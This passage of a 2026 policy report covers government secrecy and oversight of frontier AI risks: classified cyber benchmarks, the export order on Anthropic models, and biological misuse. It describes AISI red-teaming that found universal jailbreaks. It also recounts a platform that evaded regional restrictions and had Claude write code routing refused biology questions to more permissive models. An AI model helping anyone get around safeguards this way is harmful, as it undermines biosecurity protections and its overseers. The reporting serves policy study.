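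Concern about hacking started this dispute. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials who had mocked fears about AI a year earlier began to consider reviewing models before release, and attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic was offering a preview of Mythos to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed its plan to expand the number to 120 because the model was so good at finding ways to break into software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that in April the two companies gave congressional staff separate classified briefings on their recent models, which dealt with the security of critical infrastructure. These briefings came within about a month of the Mythos preview, whereas nearly a year of biological designations had led to no publicly known equivalent.

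Biology did come up in one later restriction. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the new Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which linked the instruction to growing concern that models could help with cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and sharing results inside the government. The instruction withheld the reviews from the public but did not classify them. Biology was probably a secondary reason for it, because the order is about cyber capabilities.

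Senator Budd, a Republican, objected to the instruction. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also pointed out that CAISI's public reports had warned American companies about security weaknesses in Chinese models. Keeping test results secret also hurts the government if it wants customers to choose American products.

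### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on biological safeguards more intensively than any other government body whose work OpenAI has described. It began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, two months before the first High rating, and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. OpenAI gave them unfinished versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

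AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would fix it, and AISI would try again. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI reports that over four rounds AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and that OpenAI fixed all seven. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Anyone developing a new universal attack would need sophisticated techniques and would set off many alarms, probably leading to a ban. AISI had help that no real attacker would get, so an outsider might not have been able to repeat its successes.

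These tests measured the strength of the safeguards, not uplift. OpenAI describes them as continuous work not tied to any launch, so they were not a response to one designation. The public accounts give the number of attacks and the kinds of repair but leave out the methods. Similarly, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 does not name two models in which its testers found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse. The testers needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for the other, which was released six months later.

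The European Union asks developers for more information and promises to keep much of it confidential. Companies can sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks for their most powerful models, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the time such a model goes on sale in the EU, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on its tests and on why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

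The AI Office is supposed to receive the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. If the United States classified a test result about an American model, the company might have to omit it from the report, and European officials would have less information for judging a product sold in their own market.

Work on the Code began before the designations, so it was not a reaction to them either. The AI Act, which calls for such a code, became law in 2024, and the Code's first draft appeared that November. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not impose fines under them until August 2026 and depended on companies' cooperation in the meantime.

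In September 2024, eight months before the first designations, a Chinese national standards committee issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version, issued a year later, also covered this risk. Both documents are general guidance. Chinese officials do not appear to have commented publicly on the American designations.

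### Who decided what stayed private

In biology and chemistry, developers made most of the decisions about secrecy. The safeguards section of the ChatGPT agent system card is a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI left out details that might help attackers. A group of OpenAI's leaders used the full report to decide that the safeguards were good enough. In the nuclear tests of Claude, by contrast, the government kept the results and decided what Anthropic's staff could see.

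In one experiment described in the card, OpenAI asked contractors with scientific training outside biology to take two written quizzes on making biological weapons. Each took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and its safeguards, and the other with only search engines and similar resources. On one quiz the average score was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it, and on the other the averages were nearly equal. OpenAI published these averages, the number of participants and the margins of error, but not the questions. Readers can therefore see that the model with its safeguards made no large difference, but cannot judge whether the quizzes tested the knowledge an attacker would most need.

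The industry had started to work out common rules for sharing information about safety tests before the first designation. Early in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, proposed preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety tests. The tiers sort information about a test by how widely a developer should share it, so that the public can learn the purpose and overall result while only trusted specialists see details that could help someone build a weapon. Governments separate public from secret information in a similar way, but under this proposal the companies decide what belongs in each tier and face no legal penalty for ignoring the tiers.

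Under a tier system, a developer may withhold some information. The STREAM standard sets out what a developer should disclose about question-based chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows the standard explains how the test relates to a real threat, how the answers were scored, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities and how human experts did on the same questions. It should also state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, which Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2.

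STREAM is voluntary too. It can make a weak system card easier to recognize, but it gives outsiders no right to see the evidence, and developers can still withhold questions they consider too dangerous to publish. Officials who wanted to know more needed either the developers' consent, through agreements like CAISI's, or the reports that the Code requires of its signatories.

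## The classified cyber benchmark and the export order of June 2026

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era export rule on AI because it thought the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Thirteen months later, an order from the same department led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. The change was mostly due to AI models' hacking ability. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the new policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at breaking into software. President Trump called off signing a first executive order in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and signed a narrower one on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's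 *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* thought the only major difference between the two orders was that the second gave the government 30 days to review a model instead of 90.

### How Section 3 works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing advanced models. The text that the White House issued describes these steps:

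1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
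3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, although many news reports say they end at public release. If a company plans to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, the government can have it from 1 September, about six weeks before the public.

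Developers can decline to take part. Section 3 also states that it does not authorize a mandatory license or permit to develop or release a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define a covered model too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

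The benchmark measures only cyber capability. The other operative parts of the order concern defending computer networks, repairing software and prosecuting people who use AI to hack. The text does not mention biology, chemistry or weapons. A model that gave a terrorist a great deal of help with a pathogen would stay below the threshold if it were poor at hacking.

Some reports described the order differently. Daily Security Review's *Trump Signs Executive Order for National Security Review of AI Models* listed "bioweapons research assistance" among the abilities the government would assess, and reported that selected developers had to cooperate. The order's text supports neither claim. Anyone who relied on such a report could easily conclude that the forecast about biological weapons had partly come true in June 2026.

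### What became secret

The government classified its own test, which it could do without a new law. In the text, "classified" describes the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too.

The order does not classify a model, its weights or the research behind it. When a developer hands over a model, the government must accept suitable rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which protect the company's secrets from careless or dishonest officials. If the model were classified, the rules would instead protect a government secret from the company's uncleared staff, and the company could not put the model on general sale at the end of the month.

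The administration did act against the theft of model weights on 5 June, when President Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it instructs defense, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centers. The memorandum also directs national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their own staff.

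### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order did not require the framework to be classified, so policymakers expected to read it. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

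According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed at White House meetings said that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, only some employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

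If that account is right, the framework could be broader than the order. A biological danger is a national security risk, so officials could use the undefined phrase to review a model for biological reasons, although Axios' sources did not mention biology. The framework is narrower in another way, because it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer's filters give the least protection on these models, since users can remove the filters.

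### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The group sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), which was written on its behalf. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

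The first release came within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus learned very little from them except that the director of the science office and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government did have to supply an index describing what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes:

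| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, and privileged advice |
| A draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

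The index is more informative than the blacked-out pages. The only record the government identified as covering its legal authority is a draft from nine days before the President signed the order. The messages show that officials were approving early customers by 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished.

The first row also leaves it unclear whether the framework is classified. In August the official spoke of it as unclassified. By October the government was withholding it under the exemption for classified national security information and arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified the document in the meantime, or it may always have contained a few classified passages, such as the threshold. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons are valid.

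### The argument over secret standards

The case for a secret benchmark is fairly strong. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that publishing the test would let adversaries work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Publishing the questions would also make scores misleading, which is why Scale AI withholds the DualChem questions.

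Semafor columnist Reed defended keeping the wider process private too. He argued that the government does not yet have a reliable safety test to hide, and that the reviews mainly give officials early knowledge of what is coming. He said this knowledge is useful for both attack and defense, and that any government would want to keep it to itself. He compared AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, when people had not yet learned how to make flying safe. His argument justifies secrecy about what the government learns from a model, but it is less persuasive about the rules a company has to follow, because a company cannot follow rules it has not seen.

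Hickok points out that the public can examine the criteria for approving drugs and cars, and that courts and independent experts can later review the decisions. The order provides for neither, and does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. A developer's engineers who lack clearances may never learn why the NSA designated their model. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

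The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centers with secure facilities check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The benchmark could stay classified under this proposal.

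The Center for American Progress worries more about favoritism. It imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened. The secrecy concerns groups on both the left and the right, more than two dozen of which have asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

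The critics' case is strongest when they ask for the procedure, the partner criteria and the legal authority, because a hostile state would gain little from knowing which office makes a decision or how a hospital can apply for early access. The test questions could be far more useful to it, but most of the critics' proposals would keep those secret.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department acted on two models ten days after the President signed the order, but did not use the order. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell one company that it needs an export license for a named item, and it does not have to publish them or consult the public first.

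Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the rule applied "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

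Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter allowed to use them.

The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic described a narrow flaw that revealed a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's account in an open letter, according to the Atlantic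 Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The Center for Data Innovation reports that the government presented its evidence verbally, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models and reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Neither side's account involves biological or chemical weapons.

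The department eased the restriction in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter lifting the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of making the general release it had planned. It had to wait until 8 July for approval of a broad launch.

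On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. DW reports that Anthropic made commitments in return, including to proactively look for and address security problems. The department did not publish a standard that another developer could use to avoid similar restrictions.

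### The legal basis and the objections to it

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, an export regulation, lets the department require a license when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

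The second provision fits the letter poorly. The regulation is tied to particular countries, while the letter's license requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including Canadians using Fable 5 for ordinary office work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that foreign military intelligence might well want these models, but the law firm knows of no precedent for such broad coverage.

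It is also unclear whether the regulations control models. They define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The Biden-era rule would have settled part of the question by adding model weights to the control list, but the department had rescinded it.

The hardest question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Between 2009 and 2014 the department said in three opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

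Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that giving access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with great effort, from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations still allow companies to share that version with foreigners in the United States.

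Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He thinks the law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would not have affected customers, who never receive them, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. He also thinks the department could argue that an answer is controlled if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

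Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. It also raised an exemption in sanctions law for "informational materials", which relates to the free speech questions discussed earlier.

### The official defense

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he acknowledged there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter that imposes a license requirement.

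Representative Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said "It wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not describe CAISI's findings, so his answer gives no way to check the assessment.

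Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler's account of the procedure may not answer this larger objection, even if it is correct. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could act more openly by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a control based on them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a clear process set out in a statute.

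Another member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward when the June order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer is the best evidence for those who call the system de facto licensing. The letter is formally consistent with Section 3, which creates no license requirement, because the letter relied on different laws, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer will still remember what happened to Anthropic.

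### How these measures compare with the forecast

The 2026 measures resemble parts of the chain from uplift to classification described earlier, but they concern hacking rather than biological or chemical weapons.

| Measure | Part of the forecast it resembles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark | Officials get test results that they trust | The test is secret, but the model can still go on sale |
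| Unpublished framework | Officials decide that secrecy reduces the danger | It hides the government's procedure and leaves the company's research alone |
| Trusted partners | Officials choose how to control a dangerous model | They chose managed access |
| Export order | Officials conclude that a developer's safeguards are inadequate | They used a license requirement, then withdrew it |

The export order went furthest, because officials acted against models already on the market. For two weeks its public effect was even harsher than classification might have been, because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality and even cleared users could not count on access. The letter restricted access by nationality. An American chemist with no security clearance could lawfully have used Fable 5, while a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's office could not. If the government had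 classified the model, the chemist would have lost access too.

A license requirement also does not classify information about the item. Anthropic could still publish test results, describe how the models worked and argue in public that the government was wrong. Its American staff could keep working on the weights without clearances. Lutnick could end the restriction with a letter, because nobody had to decide whether a secret had already been disclosed to the customers who used Fable 5 before the shutdown.

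Export law, unlike classification law, gave the department power over an item that a private company made and owns. That power might be easier to use against a model over biological or chemical weapons than over hacking. Just Security explains that the department can send is-informed letters about any activity that it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and that it has often used this authority to restrict chip sales to China. A letter based on weapons uplift would not need the awkward rule about military intelligence, although the department would still have to show that answering a question is an export.

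## Biological risk policy from July to December 2026

The US government returned to biological risk in the summer of 2026, while it was still working out how to review models for hacking. Over the next six months the White House cut off funding for dangerous biological research, got six AI companies to sign a voluntary safety agreement, and finally replaced its rules on synthetic DNA. In September Anthropic described five research projects in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development.

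### The July policy on dangerous research

The White House science office approved the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July, and HHS, the federal health department, announced it on 28 July. Its main target is "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a germ or toxin more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could do serious damage to society. The policy also covers research abroad:

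| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could turn into dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent body reviews and recommends it |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

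A scientist whose project unexpectedly turns into prohibited research must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Agencies can end the grants of anyone who breaks the rules and refuse them new life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, although ignoring this advice may count against them if they later apply for federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by US organizations would require a new law.

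The policy does not restrict most AI research. If a scientist designs an organism on a computer and then proposes to make it in a laboratory, the proposal has to pass the same checks as any other. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including training a model that designs new organisms, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. A university team could therefore use a federal grant to train such a model and publish its weights without breaking the policy. The policy also does not cover a company that trains a chatbot with its own money.

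Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose to watch the field instead of banning AI in hazardous projects. The science office will convene an interagency group to monitor AI and biology, but the group will have no power under the policy to test a model or block its release. The policy therefore does little about specialized biological models. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and other universities that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments.

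The policy has no procedure for classifying results either, and its controls on information are milder. A project's risk plan can include strict cybersecurity, limits on sharing technology and a warning to the journal before the scientists submit a paper. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and journals should consider reviewing sensitive manuscripts more closely. According to ASPR's summary page of the same title, officials do not intend the policy to stop researchers from publishing.

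A 2012 policy covered 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the response to a risky project could include classifying the research or ending its funding. The July policy, written more than a year after the first high-risk designations of AI models, replaces the 2012 policy and does not mention classification. Officials can probably still classify results that scientists produce for the government, because the new policy leaves other federal law in place.

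### The August initiative and the DNA rule

The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing a person familiar with the meetings, reported that OpenAI held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies that summer. According to the same article, Politico reported in August that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top health department official. The cybersecurity office's role suggests that officials wanted to extend the work they had begun on hacking, but it does not show whether they planned to test models for biological risks or keep any results secret.

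The initiative had few specialists to draw on. Besides the White House cuts described earlier, reorganizations had broken up parts of the intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. Developers were also under pressure to relax their safeguards. Private-sector researchers complained that the biology restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and Anthropic loosened them in August.

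The DNA screening policy appeared on 5 November, 15 months after the President's deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify both the customer and the sequence. NIST will write the standards and the tests for checking suppliers. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the companies whose AI models helped design the DNA.

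According to NIST, AI might design dangerous sequences that current screening software cannot detect. The Inquirer reports that Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that the software missed, and then patched the gaps. The new policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. In June the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. They warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers keeping bad actors from biological weapons will erode.

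### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* on 10 September 2026. It covers misuse ranging from espionage to dating scams, and its section on biology describes five cases. Anthropic knew of no other company that had publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its own platform to develop biological weapons.

| Research | Use of Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
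|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, with the work planned at a military institute | Help with a grant application | Blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit research papers from the project |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning studies and analyzing data | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
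| Animal venoms as a source of medicines | A catalog of venom molecules and a program for designing new ones | Allowed most of the work |
| Toxins, for a national research program | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Allowed most of the work |

The mosquito virus case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked the grant application. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its users' traffic through American servers to hide where it came from. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that passed sensitive questions to a competitor's model.

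Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary Claude subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models. The operator had described this to Claude as a way around excessive refusals. Filters on one company's model are less useful when an equally capable model will answer. The Inquirer reports that OpenAI tested leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, and found in July that they lacked comparable protections.

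Anthropic was confident that people in these cases had evaded its regional restrictions, but much less confident about why. It calls them working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. Volz likewise reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

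Some of the behavior was suspicious. The toxin researcher, for example, told Claude to keep the proteins' identities vague in quarterly reports. But scientists sometimes conceal unpublished work from rivals, and anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude.

Anthropic replies that a careful weapons program would look innocent. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The example shows that a scientist's good intentions do not make a project safe, but not that any of the five projects belonged to a weapons program.

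### Why the cases do not measure uplift

The cases are evidence that people tried to misuse Claude by breaking Anthropic's rules to get help with research that could serve a weapon. Measuring uplift would require knowing how the same scientists would have done with other resources, which nobody knows. The smallpox-related application took about an hour with Claude Opus 5, but the customer might have written an equally good one in a week without it. The cases also do not show whether any experiment worked better because of Claude.

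Anthropic judged that its models gave the bird flu researcher limited, mostly clerical uplift, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 could not do biology at an expert's level. This is an informed guess by the company that sells the models. The researcher seems to have belonged to a group with its own virus samples, so the case provides no evidence about what a novice could do.

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable and novel, not typical of misuse, so they cannot show how common dangerous research is among Claude's users. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five projects used Fable or Mythos, so the cases also cannot show how much Anthropic's strongest models would help.

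ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, highlights Anthropic's statement that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This is consistent with the ASL-3 decision on Claude Opus 4, which was about people with basic training rather than experts. Anthropic no longer gives the same assurance about its current models.

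Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that filters cannot allow valuable research while blocking harmful research that looks the same. It now considers managed access the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Managed access means checking a scientist's identity and institution, and keeping enough data to notice misuse later.

Keeping a model's weights secret would not stop outsiders from training a copy on its answers. In its report, Anthropic said it had caught seven Chinese AI developers doing this with Claude since February. One of them, Alibaba, was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic had seen no such attempts against Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public. Its experiments suggest that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the answers contain little biology,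 and that it does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasize this danger, since the copies compete with its products.

The Congressional Research Service told Congress in its November briefing that the scientists had evaded safeguards, and included Anthropic's caveat about their intentions. Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards instead of relying on voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are reviewed for serious national security risks.

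They also cite a poll that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September. Of the more than 100 specialists who answered, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the chance of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The poll suggests that national security specialists would take a developer's warning seriously, although it cannot fill the gap in the evidence on uplift.

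### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

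Such commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they relate to biological weapons mainly through the company's own safety policy. An auditor could check, for example, whether OpenAI had applied the safeguards its policy requires for a model rated High in biology. Checking whether the rating was right would be a much larger job. The ordinary classification rules probably would not cover a private auditor's findings.

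### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law that gives the government broad power over AI, in biology or in general. The Congressional Research Service describes three Senate bills that touch on the subject:

- S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI. It also addresses the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats.
- S. 4069 would have NIST set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models, which could help drug developers and might also make models more capable in dangerous areas.
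- S. 4363 would have the next federal assessment of biological threats consider engineered biology, and how to modernize the government's legal powers.

According to the research service, these bills deal with standards, data and planning, not secrecy. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

Anthropic proposed its own framework for governments in June 2026. Developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Like classification, the framework would give the government more authority over developers, but it would make more of the test results public, whereas the public would learn less under classification.

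### SecureBio's warning about an improvised response

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, written after the Commerce Department had lifted the June export order on Fable 5, warns that a model with dangerous biological abilities could provoke a hurried reaction like the one that followed the advances in hacking. It does not specifically forecast classification. It says that in June officials conveyed their worries about Fable's safeguards through informal talks, and that the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users.

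SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology. A model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, so testers can see directly whether it succeeds, but a biological attack also faces the physical obstacles described earlier. Officials would therefore more likely see uplift increase gradually than cross a clear threshold, and they might be unprepared for the new ability and the argument over whether it was dangerous. A wrong decision could also do more harm, because a disease spreads by itself.

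SecureBio proposes three remedies. The government would require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and would give legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. Testers would standardize their methods so that scores are comparable across models. Only verified users would get advanced biological capabilities by default. Virginia has already ordered a study of a voluntary system in which independent experts would check models and award a seal of approval.

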